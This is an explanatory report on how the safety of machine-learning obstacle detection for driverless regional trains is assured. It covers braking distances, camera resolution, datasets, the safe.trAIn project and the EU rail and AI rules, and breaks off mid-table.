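# Obstacle detection by machine-learning vision on railways: how its safety is assured and what explanations the safety case needs

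## Why does a driverless train need machine-learning vision, and how does it detect an obstacle?

Obstacle detection on a railway means finding people and objects on the track ahead early enough to sound the horn or brake. On most lines the driver does this by eye. Manufacturers and research institutes, many of them in Germany, are trying to use sensors and software for this instead, so that trains can run without a driver on ordinary regional lines. The software relies on machine learning. Engineers give a neural network many labelled images rather than a written description of a person on the track, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs fit the labels. This is a problem for safety because nobody can tell from those parameters what the network will do with the next image.

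The main reason for driverless trains is a shortage of drivers. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß expect operators to lack several thousand drivers in the coming years as older staff retire (*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the manufacturer Siemens Mobility's final report on the research project safe.trAIn). They also hope driverless trains will allow denser and more flexible timetables.

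The rail industry uses a Grade of Automation (GoA) to describe how much of a train's operation is automated. The table combines the descriptions in *OSDaR23* (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023), *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) and *Safe.trAIn* (Fraunhofer IKS).

| Grade | How the train runs | Who or what watches the track |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | The driver drives on sight, with no automation | Driver |
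| GoA1 | The driver follows signals; equipment intervenes if the driver overlooks one | Driver |
| GoA2 | A technical system accelerates and brakes between stops; the driver starts the train and works the doors | Driver |
| GoA3 | The system drives; an attendant on board works the doors and can take over | System |
| GoA4 | The system drives with no staff on board; a control centre can intervene | System |

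The large step is from GoA2 to GoA3, where the train no longer has a driver watching the track. A rail industry survey cited by Tagiew and colleagues found that monitoring the path ahead was the hardest of the driver's tasks to automate.

### Why driverless metros do not settle the matter

Driverless trains date from the 1970s, according to Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, and carry 25 million people a day, according to Lauthier (2026) in *Safety First*, an industry talk. But these are mostly closed systems, where tunnels, fences and platform doors keep the track clear. The driverless underground in Nuremberg, for example, runs largely in tunnels and other enclosed places, so its trains need no cameras to look for obstacles. The good record of the metros is therefore evidence about automatic driving and train control,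 but hardly any evidence about obstacle detection.

A regional line has level crossings, open platforms, long unfenced stretches, and vegetation growing towards the track. Lauthier adds that several companies share the line, with passenger and freight trains of differing performance, so no single operator can buy one integrated system and close the site around it. A driverless train on such a line therefore needs onboard equipment to detect the obstacles that a fence keeps off a metro track.

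### How far ahead the system has to work

A train cannot swerve. Tagiew and colleagues count two possible reactions to an obstacle, the whistle and the emergency brake, so most things turn on distance. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. Take a train at 120 km/h, which is 33.3 m/s, and assume that it brakes at 0.7 m/s²:

33.3² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 790 m

At about 120 km/h, every second before the brakes take hold adds 33 m to the stopping distance. The braking distance itself depends on the assumed deceleration. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) uses 1 m/s² in its example, which would reduce the braking distance to about 560 m. Heavier or faster trains need more distance. *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* (2025) gives braking distances of up to 1,000 m for trains, compared with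 about 70 m for a car.

The pinhole model, the simplest model of a camera, gives the size of a person in an image at 790 m. In this model, an object of height H at distance d is h = f × H / d pixels tall, where f is the focal length in pixels. For an image w pixels wide with a horizontal field of view θ, f = (w/2) / tan(θ/2). The table applies this to a person 1.7 m tall, and its last row uses the camera used for the RailGoerl24 dataset.

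| Camera | f in pixels | Height of the person at 790 m | Distance at which the person is 20 pixels high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pixels wide, 10° field | 22,860 | 49 pixels | 1,940 m |
| 4,000 pixels wide, 60° field | 3,460 | 7 pixels | 290 m |
| 1,920 pixels wide, 85.7° field | 1,035 | 2 pixels | 88 m |

*SynRailObs* (2025), a paper that presents artificial training images of railway obstacles, tested four common detectors at different distances. On obstacles within 15 m, they scored between 69 and 74 out of 100 for mean average precision, which rewards correct detections and penalises false ones. At 60 to 75 m, where obstacles shrank to about 20 pixels or less, they scored between 42 and 48. Part of the drop may come from the data, since distant obstacles made up only a small fraction of the images. Still, seven pixels is well below the 20 or so at which the detectors' scores had already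 dropped.

The narrow lens solves this problem but covers little width. At 790 m, a 10° field is only about 140 m wide, so a camera pointing straight ahead loses the track at that distance on any curve with a radius below roughly 4.5 km. For this reason, Tagiew and colleagues advise using several high-resolution cameras with narrow fields, pointed at different angles.

Human drivers do not detect obstacles at 790 m either. The same paper collects median distances at which people detect objects from a train: 240 m for a person by day, 400 m for a person in a safety jacket, and less than 60 m at night. A driver who is travelling at 120 km/h and brakes fully 240 m away still reaches the person at about 100 km/h, after about eight seconds of warning from the horn. The target safe.trAIn adopted, to be as good as a driver, is therefore much weaker at line speed than a requirement to stop in time.

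Detecting obstacles in time is easier for trams than for main-line trains, because the distances on the main line are about ten times as long. *The Autonomous Siemens Tram* (2021) reports that, in trials, a self-driving tram built by Siemens reliably detected a pram at more than 80 m. Its braking distance from 50 km/h was about 80 m, so the engineers limited it to 40 km/h near pedestrian crossings to keep a margin.

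### From sensor to brake

A camera captures fine detail but does not measure distance directly. Lidar measures distance accurately by timing the return of laser pulses, but *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* puts its range at 250 to 500 m. Radar uses radio waves and copes better with bad weather and poor light. Braking at 0.7 m/s², a train can stop within 250 m from about 67 km/h and within 500 m from about 95 km/h. When its braking distance exceeds the lidar's range, the train relies mainly on cameras to detect obstacles beyond that range.

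Sources differ on whether the train needs machine learning at all. Zeller, an engineer at Siemens, explicitly assumes that only machine learning can currently do the job, and Meller and colleagues also judge conventional automation insufficient. But two related German projects mostly do without it. AutomatedTrain, which moves trains to and from their parking tracks, uses no AI for obstacle detection, and ARTE, which studies GoA3 on a line in Lower Saxony, favours deterministic technology for its safety functions. The two positions may be compatible. Lidar can detect a solid object on the track without any learning, but it is harder to identify the object or to find it in a camera image beyond lidar's range. On this reading, the case for machine learning gets stronger as speed increases and is weakest in the yard.

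An object is an obstacle only if it lies in the train's path, and on a four-track line most objects do not. A separate network therefore marks which pixels belong to the train's own track. In the Siemens prototype, software combines those markings with the camera's calibration and known constraints of railway geometry to reconstruct the track's course in three dimensions, then works out the space the train will sweep. *Integrating Object Detection, LiDAR-Enhanced Depth Estimation, and Segmentation Models for Railway Environments* (Giannico, Nesti and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method, widening the marked strip by a fixed proportion on either side.

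They also report that when an obstacle stands directly on the track, the network may mark the track incompletely or in fragments. This is probably because its training images seldom showed an occupied track. They work around the problem by keeping the last valid marking. The failure occurs in the situation the system is designed for, and a test on empty track would not reveal it.

**People and large objects.** The detector is the component that marks people or objects in the sensor data. Meller and colleagues describe two detectors for people. One assigns every pixel in the image to a class and separates individual people. The other is a much smaller three-layer network that is easier to explain. For large objects, Siemens built a detector on foundation models, which are networks that others have already trained on very broad data. Detecting large objects is the more open-ended task because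 no list of them is complete. Tagiew and colleagues, for example, mention bicycles hanging from the overhead line.

A detector can miss a real obstacle or raise a false alarm when there is none. Recall is the share of real obstacles that it detects, so a detector that marks 190 of 200 people has a recall of 95 percent. False alarms need attention because the track is nearly always empty. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* explains that this creates far more occasions for a false alarm than for a miss. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 in an hour. If one in 10,000 led to a false alarm, and each alarm applied the brakes, the train would make between three and four needless emergency stops every hour.

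With a camera alone, the system can estimate an object's distance from the pinhole formula d = f × H / h, where f is the focal length in pixels, H is an assumed height for that kind of object and h is its height in the image in pixels. *Telescope* (2026), a paper on very long-range detection from road vehicles, uses this method out to a kilometre. Any error in the assumed height produces a proportional error in the distance, so a system that mistakes a 1.1 m child for a 1.7 m adult places the child 55 percent too far away. Pixel errors also matter more when the object's image is small. At 790 m, an error of one pixel shifts the estimate by about 16 m with the 10° lens and by more than 100 m with the 60° lens.

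Giannico and colleagues instead use a third network to estimate the depth of every pixel, then correct the estimate with lidar. At each point the lidar measured, they take the difference between the measured and estimated depth, interpolate these differences across the image, and add them to the estimate. They take an object's distance to be the most frequent depth within its outline or, more cautiously, the average of the nearest few percent of those depths. Their mean error was as low as 0.63 m on synthetic images.

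The next stage, **fusion**, merges the sensors' measurements and detections into one model of the surroundings. The prototype in safe.trAIn first joined measurements of the same kind, such as the point clouds of two lidars, then camera detections with lidar points, then everything else. The fusion is built around a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts where each object should be next and corrects the prediction with each new measurement, so that estimates of position and confidence become more reliable over several images. The designers can require several sensors to agree before an object counts, which reduces false alarms, or accept a detection from a single sensor, which reduces misses. The prototype mixed the two rules, but how much safety this redundancy adds is a separate question.

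**The decision to brake.** Meller and colleagues divide the space ahead of the train into three zones. The system only tracks objects in the outer observation zone. It prepares to react to an object in the warning zone, which is closer to the train's path, and reacts immediately to anything in the danger zone, which adjoins or overlaps the swept space.

### The images that detectors learn from

A network trained on street scenes is trained on few examples of railway tracks and almost none of people lying on them. Public railway data are scarce, and the two most relevant datasets here are German.

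OSDaR23 was the first public railway dataset with several kinds of sensor. DB Netz, then German Railways' infrastructure company, recorded it in Hamburg in September 2021 with nine cameras (three of them infrared), six lidars and a radar on the front of a track maintenance vehicle. Annotators marked 204,091 instances of 20 kinds of object, more than 73,000 of them people. The dataset covers only 1,534 moments, or about two and a half minutes at ten moments a second. Bätz and colleagues note that it has no rural scenes. Its object classes do not include fallen trees, rocks or landslides, and the recordings show no damaged track or slipped loads.

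Tagiew and colleagues also chose no specific operational design domain (ODD) for OSDaR23. An ODD is the set of conditions in which a system may operate, including the line, speed, weather, light and kinds of obstacle. Without one, nobody can say whether a dataset is complete, because there is no defined set of conditions for it to cover.

*RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset filmed on one day in April 2024 at a test centre of the inspection company TÜV SÜD in Görlitz. Amateur actors staged scenes that would be too dangerous to film in normal rail traffic. The scenes include children and elderly people, people with and without warning jackets, a person lying on the rails and one in a kangaroo costume. The dataset contains 12,205 images with 33,556 boxes around persons, the only annotated class. All the images were taken at one place, in daylight, with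 a single wide-angle camera. To protect the actors, the train always moved away from them, so the sequences cannot replace footage of an approaching train. At a main-line braking distance of 790 m, a person would be only about two pixels high in this camera (last row of the pixel table). The dataset can therefore help to test whether a detector recognises a person in an unusual posture, but not whether it does so at that distance.

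OSDaR23's publishers blurred the faces in its images, but the RailGoerl24 team left faces unblurred, with the actors' agreement, because a network might learn to detect the blur instead of the person. Researchers call such a network a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its questioner's posture. Its recall would look excellent on test images with the same blur. A saliency map, an overlay showing which parts of an image most influenced a particular output, is one tool for catching this problem. A reviewer would still have to decide whether the network reacted to the face or the blur, since both are in the same place.

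Newer collections are larger. Bätz and colleagues list OSDaR26, a successor with 15,646 moments recorded by multiple sensors, some of them on rural lines. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026) presents 88 minutes of recordings with more than seven million annotations. DB InfraGO, which owns the dataset, shares it only on request.

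### The safe.trAIn project

Much of what follows draws on the safe.trAIn project, which Siemens led from January 2022 to March 2025 with German federal funding. The partners included two Fraunhofer research institutes, two universities, several software companies, the standards bodies DIN and VDE, and the inspection companies TÜV Nord, TÜV Süd and TÜV Rheinland. The project focused more on how to show that a machine-learning obstacle detector is safe enough than on building the best one.

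The project had two use cases: detecting people on the track, such as workers, trespassers and playing children, whom the train might injure, and detecting large objects, such as trees, rocks, cars and other trains, which might injure the passengers. The project began with people because data and experience from the car industry were already available, and turned to large objects in its second half. Meller and colleagues quote a German operating rule that obliges drivers to look out for irregularities that could endanger the train, and they treat both use cases as matching it. Zeller ties only the large objects to current rules and describes the protection of people on the track as "probably needed for public acceptance".

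A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assessor is an independent person or body that judges whether the argument is adequate. The project did not aim to produce a complete safety case or obtain an approval, and it did neither. Meller and colleagues say they wanted to show the procedure on a prototype. They tested it mostly in simulation, with artificial images and with recordings from a railway site in Berlin-Spandau where a test vehicle approached dummies of people and cars. The TÜV companies then assessed the concept and found the approach plausible, with reservations because the system was only a prototype. They were also partners in the project, so their assessment was less independent than an approval requires.

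### Helping a driver or replacing one

Diotallevi and colleagues say their data can be used to assist the driver in GoA2 or to take over the watch completely in GoA4. The same network can serve in both, but a missed obstacle can have different consequences because in GoA2 a driver is also watching the track.

On open main lines, the second use was still research in 2025. Zeller's overview of April that year lists driverless running in open surroundings under "No product available today", and Meller and colleagues agree. The Berlin project BerDiBa has tried learned obstacle detection under real conditions, for instance on suburban lines, with remote control envisaged for situations the automation cannot handle. ARTE and AutomatedTrain aim at trains without a driver but, as described above, largely without learned detection. In 2026, Lauthier counted heavy freight trains between mine and port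 among the driverless systems already running, but still listed main lines as part of the "next frontier". For certification, his first option is to keep AI in an advisory role under a conventional control system with its own safety certificate.

Giannico and colleagues also present their system as an aid to the driver. It highlights objects on or near the track on a display in the cab, and the driver decides whether to stop, slow down or ignore the alert. They point out that at high speed the braking distance often exceeds the range of the sensors, so the system may detect an obstacle too late for the train to avoid it. They see the system as useful mainly at low speed, in stations, in shunting yards and at level crossings.

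## Which rules apply, and do they require the system to be explainable?

None of the main European rules for approving a main-line train requires a learned obstacle detector to be explainable. The EU's AI Act has such requirements, but they do not directly bind a train manufacturer. Explanations matter mainly because the manufacturer has to convince an independent assessor that the detector is safe. The railway standards that normally show how to do this assume software that people can read and check.

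The central legal text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, which governs how companies assess the risks of a change to the railway. The table shows the status of this regulation and the other texts.

| Text | Subject | Binding for a main-line detector? | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 402/2013 | Risk assessment of changes to the railway | Yes | Absent |
| EN 50126 | Reliability and safety over a system's whole life | Not by itself, but usual in approvals | Absent |
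| EN 50129 | Safety case for electronic signalling systems | Not by itself, but usual in approvals | Absent |
| EN 50716 | Railway software | Not by itself, but usual in approvals | Absent |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and safety functions in any industry | No | Recommended as a point to consider |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk AI systems | Only through later rail law | Required in part: users must be able to interpret the output |
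| DIN DKE SPEC 99002 and 99004 | Terms, and description of operating conditions | No | Absent |

### The path to approval

A vehicle needs an authorisation under Directive (EU) 2016/797, the Interoperability Directive, before it can run on European main lines. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) describes how a driverless train would get one. The applicant must show that the vehicle's subsystems meet the directive's essential requirements, that they are compatible with each other, that the vehicle integrates them safely, and that it suits the network. The Technical Specifications for Interoperability (TSIs) give the details. A vision system would count as onboard control-command and signalling equipment, and the TSI for that equipment requires a risk assessment under Regulation 402/2013.

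The company responsible for this assessment is the "proposer", which may be a train operator, an infrastructure manager or a manufacturer. It normally first judges whether a change is significant, based on the consequences of a failure, the change's novelty and complexity, how well the proposer can monitor it, whether it can be reversed, and the combined effect of earlier small changes. A detector that watches the track in place of the driver would almost certainly be significant, and the TSI requires the assessment even for changes that are not.

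The proposer then defines the system, including its boundaries, its environment and the assumptions that limit the assessment. It enters all reasonably foreseeable hazards in a hazard record and decides whether the risk from each is acceptable. The safety measures it relies on become safety requirements, and it must show that the system meets them. Finally, it declares in writing that it controls all identified hazards and their risks to an acceptable level.

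### Three ways of accepting a risk

The regulation offers three grounds for accepting a risk. The proposer can choose among them, and the assessor may not impose one.

One option is to apply codes of practice, which are written rules that control a hazard when people apply them correctly. If a suitable code covers the hazard, the proposer need not analyse the risk further. If the code is not widely recognised in the railway sector, the proposer must justify it and the assessor must find it acceptable. Learned obstacle detection has no established code. Meller and colleagues identified more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources with potentially useful guidance. For most of these sources, they found too little experience to recommend how to apply them at a particular safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for the confidence that a safety function requires.

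The proposer can instead compare the new system with a similar one that has proved acceptably safe in use. Tagiew and Balaji argue that the human driver can serve as this reference system.

If neither ground covers the hazard, the proposer has to estimate the risk explicitly. For failures of technical functions, the regulation contains two design targets:

- If a failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once it has shown a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour.
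- If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the rate is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour.

The second figure is a limit of one such failure in ten million hours, which 100 trains would take 20 years to accumulate if each ran 5,000 hours a year. A less demanding target is possible if the failure does not lead directly to the accident and the proposer can show that other barriers keep the level of safety the same. The figures are hourly rates, but a detector's misses matter only when there is an obstacle, so safe.trAIn expressed its own target differently.

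Besides meeting the target rate, the proposer has to control systematic failures through processes "defined in commonly acknowledged relevant standards". Systematic failures recur under particular inputs or conditions, as many of a neural network's misses do. If a network with fixed parameters overlooks a person in grey clothes crouching on the ballast, it will normally overlook the same image every time. The regulation contains nothing specific to AI, but this condition makes approval by explicit risk estimation depend on recognised standards for controlling such failures, and those standards are largely missing for learned railway software.

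### What the assessor can ask for

The assessor, or "assessment body" in the regulation, can be an outside company or an independent part of the proposer's own organisation. The proposer appoints it as early as appropriate, unless other legislation designates one. It must meet the international standard for inspection bodies and be competent to assess the parts of the railway that the change affects. For a learned detector, this presumably includes competence in machine learning, although the regulation does not mention it.

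Two duties come closest to a requirement for explanations. The assessor must gain "a thorough understanding" of the change from the proposer's documents, and the proposer must make all the necessary evidence accessible. An assessor could argue that nobody thoroughly understands a detector without knowing which features of an image it relies on. The proposer could reply that the assessor needs to understand the system, its limits and its test results, but not the inner workings of the network. The wording allows either position, so the explanations required depend largely on what the two sides agree at the start.

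The assessor reports its conclusions, and the proposer decides whether and how to act on them, but must justify and document any disagreement. Because a TSI requires the assessment here, the body that certifies the equipment must accept the proposer's declaration unless it can justify and document doubts about the assumptions or the results. The national safety authority may ask for further checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk.

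Another assessor cannot reopen an accepted assessment of the same system if the system will run under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and equivalent criteria for accepting risk apply. For a detector, whether an assessment can be reused therefore depends heavily on the operational design domain (ODD). An assessor could not simply reuse a report for a flat line with little snow on an alpine line.

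### Whether the regulation has changed

The European Commission amended the regulation in 2015, giving the design targets their present form. The European Union Agency for Railways lists that amendment as the latest update in *Risk evaluation*, a page of definitions, and still refers to Regulation 402/2013 on its main page about the method, *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*.

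A revision of this method is in preparation. Michiels and Spanhoff (2025), in *CSM Review vision document*, made the agency's case for a mandate to review it and four related methods. They wanted to remove ambiguities without changing the risk assessment process itself, and they reported an emerging view that the method should cover day-to-day operation as well as changes. This could matter for a learned detector because a line's surroundings can come to differ from the training images even if nobody changes the train.

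The Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, lists a draft mandate from the Commission on the agendas of the railway safety committee's 109th meeting and the one before it. EIM, an association of railway infrastructure managers, included a review of the mandate in its 2026 work list. A new text is therefore still some way off, so a manufacturer planning an approval now has to work with the existing one.

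### Standards for software that people can read

EN 50126 covers a system's reliability, availability, maintainability and safety from the first concept to its removal from service. Engineers following it analyse the risks, derive safety requirements, assign them to parts of the system, and verify and validate the result.

EN 50129 governs the safety case for electronic signalling systems. It requires the manufacturer to supply evidence of quality management, safety management and technical safety. The last of these goes into a technical safety report, which explains why the design is safe in normal operation and when faults occur.

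EN 50716, the railway software standard, replaced EN 50128 in 2023. It covers software development from requirements through architecture and code to testing and maintenance. It sets stricter rules at higher SILs for the techniques a team uses and the evidence it keeps.

None of the three requires explainability. For conventional software there was little need to, because a reviewer can trace a requirement such as "apply the brake when an object enters the danger zone" to the lines of code that implement it. A neural network implements "detect a child" through its parameters, which a reviewer cannot check in this way. The manufacturer must still explain in the technical safety report why the function is safe, but without the code review that would normally support the explanation. Saliency maps and similar methods might supply part of what is missing, but they cannot restore the link from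 each requirement to its implementation.

Engineers from Siemens companies who worked on the same project describe EN 50716's treatment of AI differently. According to Meller and colleagues, the standard expressly recommends not using AI. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, write only that its Annex C describes the challenges of AI-based functions on an abstract level. Both accounts could be true, since an annex could describe the difficulties in general terms and also advise against using AI. But Meller and colleagues cite no clause, so it is unclear how far the advice extends. The older EN 50128 discussed AI in connection with fault correction, which is a different task from finding people in images. These standards do not ban techniques they mark "not recommended", but a team that uses one should record its reasons.

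On either account, EN 50716 gives a manufacturer no worked-out method for showing that a learned detector is safe. Zeller and Schnitzer add that EN 50126 does not yet address the development and assurance of machine-learning models. The safe.trAIn team therefore took EN 50129 as its framework and added methods from current research. Meller and colleagues reason that, with or without AI, engineers have to avoid faults during development, find them by testing, and detect and control them in operation, and that AI makes each of these tasks harder. Extending EN 50129 in this way is reasonable, but the assessor has no railway standard for judging whether the added methods are good enough.

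The car industry is somewhat further ahead. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, describes how to build a safety argument in four phases, from choosing the AI approach to verification and validation. However, Zeller and Schnitzer point out that it does not specify the AI safety requirements a system has to meet, so a railway manufacturer could follow its procedure but would not find thresholds in it to use.

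### Where a train's detector falls in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report on AI in functional safety, the discipline of making protective functions work when needed. It contains guidance but no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot certify a product against it. It classifies each use of AI by what the AI does, called the usage level, and by how well engineers can assure the technology.

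| Usage level | Role of the AI | Railway example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, which can make decisions automatically | A detector whose output triggers the brake |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A detector that alerts a driver, who decides |
| B1 and B2 | A tool for developing the safety-related system, with automatic decisions possible (B1) or not (B2) | A tool that helps engineers write the braking software |
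| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A speed planner that changes how often the safety function has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough not to affect it | A passenger counter |

The technology classes describe how far existing methods can assure the AI. In Class I, engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not fully sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that cover what the standards do not. In Class III, engineers know of no sufficient set of methods.

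Under these definitions, a detector that brakes a driverless train belongs at level A1, the most demanding use. It clearly isn't Class I, and whether it is Class II or Class III depends on how good the available methods are. Explainability matters here because, as Meller and colleagues report from the technical report, safety functions are especially hard to build with AI when the learned parameters are too complex for people to understand, analyse and verify. They conclude that developers have to open up the "black box", divide the problem into smaller parts that they can develop and check separately, use conventional safety methods wherever possible, and reduce the complexity left to the learned component. In effect, these steps are meant to get the detector into Class II.

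The project probably did not fully establish that its system belongs in Class II. Zeller and Schnitzer list concerns that the project could not show were under control, including unreliability in rare situations and the differences between artificial and real images. A manufacturer could still argue for Class II in a narrow ODD, where there are fewer rare situations to cover.

The technical report treats the degree of transparency and explainability as one of several properties that affect risk, along with others such as the level of automation and the complexity of the environment. It in effect recommends considering how well people can understand the system, but it does not prescribe saliency maps or any other method.

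The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to add requirements, with guidance and examples in separate parts. It was still in draft in 2025, so anyone starting a project needs to check its current status. Even after publication it would be a standard for all industries, so a railway proposer who wanted to use it as a code of practice might first have to convince the assessor that it was suitable.

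### Two German specifications

The safe.trAIn project also led to two railway-specific documents. According to DIN, the German standards institute, DIN DKE SPEC 99002 (March 2025) defines terms for AI in railway applications, and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (May 2025) provides a taxonomy for describing the ODD of fully automated trains. VDE's press release *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025) calls them standards, but a DIN SPEC ranks below a full standard because a small group can publish one without full industry consensus.

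SPEC 99004 is the more useful of the two for a safety case. Regulation 402/2013 requires the proposer to define the system's environment and the assumptions behind the assessment, and the specification's shared list of categories makes it easier for an assessor to notice if conditions such as snow or tunnels are missing. Zeller and Schnitzer consider an inadequately defined ODD a major safety concern for the entire development. But describing the operating conditions well does not make the system less likely to miss an obstacle, so the specification could not serve as a code of practice for that hazard. DIN plans to present both documents to the European committee for electrical and electronic railway equipment.

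### How the AI Act reaches trains

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its main product requirements on high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I and those laws require a third party to assess the product. A learned detector that brakes a train appears to qualify. A separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III mentions road traffic but not railways.

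In the Act as adopted in 2024, Annex I has two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices. Section B includes Directive (EU) 2016/797, along with laws on cars, aircraft and ship equipment. Under Article 2(2), the only provisions that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products are Article 6(1), which sets the classification rule; Articles 102 to 109, which amend the laws for individual sectors; Article 112, which deals with reviews of the Act; and, under certain conditions, the rules on regulatory test environments. A train's detector can therefore count as high-risk even though the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not directly bind its manufacturer.

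Article 106 of the AI Act links the Act to rail by adding a paragraph to Article 5 of the Interoperability Directive. Under that paragraph, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts TSIs or related acts that concern AI safety components. These requirements are in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and include transparency and human oversight. The Commission has room to adapt them because it only has to take them into account. Meller and colleagues write that the Act's requirements on transparency, traceability and risk management must be incorporated directly into development and approval. Doing so is sensible preparation for future rail rules, but their claim overstates what the Act currently requires of a train manufacturer.

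In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a table comparing the negotiating texts with the draft agreement of May 2026, names two laws to be amended in its title, the AI Act and the EU's civil aviation regulation, but not the Interoperability Directive. The title does not show whether the Omnibus changed Article 2(2) or the lists in Annex I, so a manufacturer that relies on the special treatment of rail should check the consolidated Act.

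If a future TSI adopted Article 13, the supplier would have to make the detector transparent enough for its "deployer", here the train operator, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use would have to describe, where applicable, the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. These duties would not require an explanation of each detection. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it.

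Both articles suit a GoA2 train, where a driver sees a marked object on a display and decides what to do. They are harder to apply to GoA4, where nobody on board sees the output. At 120 km/h the train covers about 330 m in ten seconds, so a person in a control centre who had to study a saliency map before overriding the detector would often be too late. Article 14 partly allows for this by requiring oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The Commission would still have to decide what effective oversight means on a train without staff.

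The assessor examines the detector before it enters service and is not a deployer, so Article 11, on technical documentation, is more relevant. The documentation must cover the system's general logic, main design choices and testing, and it is the most natural place for a manufacturer to put evidence about how the detector reaches its results.

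## How reliable must the detector be, and how could that be shown?

The safe.trAIn project set a target that the system may miss at most 1 percent of dangerous obstacles on the track. To support that figure with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs 299 independent encounters with obstacles and no misses. Explaining why 1 percent is the right target and what counts as one encounter is harder than calculating the number of encounters needed.

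### Two routes to a target

No established code of practice covers obstacle detection by machine learning, so under Regulation 402/2013 a manufacturer can either compare the detector with the human driver or estimate the risk explicitly. For an explicit estimate, the manufacturer uses how often obstacles appear and what happens if nobody reacts to work out how often the detector can be allowed to fail.

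Comparing the detector with the driver it replaces avoids having to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, argue that EU law leads to the same comparison. The law's basic aim is to preserve the existing level of safety, so a detector must at least match the driver. But they note that no rule defines how to determine that level.

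The reference system must also have similar functions and interfaces. Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to the human eye. A system that also relies on lidar and radar may not be similar enough, in which case its manufacturer would have to show equal safety in some other way.

ATO-Risk, a study for the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research (DZSF), used explicit risk estimation. Braband, Kinas and colleagues describe its method in the proceedings of the Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium (2023). The team listed the functions of a GoA3 or GoA4 train and the ways each could fail. It then used a matrix from a German standard to derive a safety requirement from the typical severity of the resulting accident and any remaining barriers against it. The method is only partly quantitative because Germany lacks the data to estimate all the parameters reliably.

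As a check, the ATO-Risk team separately analysed how reliable people are in today's operation and compared the results. This comparison with the driver relied largely on theoretical analysis, which Tagiew and Balaji consider the least realistic source on human performance. They rank simulator and field experiments higher and accident records highest, but operators seldom publish those records.

ATO-Risk also stayed at the level of general functions, and the Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium paper leaves it to manufacturers and assessors to break the results down for a particular technology. European work has a similar gap. *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from the EU's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, identifies safety requirements for failures of three main modules of an automated train. Its team did not know whether anyone had planned to add these requirements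 to the system specification.

### What the measurements of drivers show

The DZSF also funded ATO-Sense, which measured drivers' reactions in two simulators. Tagiew and Balaji published the 711 reactions: 287 from 18 drivers at the Technical University of Berlin and 424 from 25 drivers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). All the drivers were qualified, with seven to ten years of experience on average.

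The drivers travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h, under different train protection systems. Cubes 90 or 180 cm wide appeared about 800 m ahead on straight track. Some were orange like a German safety jacket (high contrast) and others were brown (low contrast). The drivers had to sound the horn when they saw a cube. They knew they would not hit it and did not have to brake.

The simulators recorded the reaction time and the remaining distance. At v metres per second, a driver who reacts after t seconds has 800 − v × t metres left. For example, a reaction time of five seconds would leave 744 m at 40 km/h but 578 m at 160 km/h. The five seconds is only an illustration, because the paper gives no average reaction times or distances. It shows histograms for 35 combinations of conditions, each with 15 to 25 reactions, and readers can calculate averages from the dataset.

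The more serious gap is that neither the project report nor the cleaned data gives the number of cubes the drivers missed. Tagiew and Balaji say the chance of a miss is obviously not zero and someone should derive it from the raw data or new experiments. Without that figure, the dataset can support a target for reaction time but not for the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when needed.

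The experiment probably also overstates how well drivers detect obstacles. They encountered a cube every few minutes, whereas a driver on a real line may go years without encountering a dangerous obstacle. The cubes also looked too large in the DLR simulator, so a 90 cm cube at 800 m covered the same visual angle as a real one at about 460 m.

The table shows some of the actual distances that Tagiew and Balaji collected from field experiments and accident records. The last column gives the highest speed from which a train braking at 0.7 m/s² from the moment of detection could stop within that distance.

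| Object | Source | Distance at detection | Highest speed for stopping in time |
|---|---|---|---|
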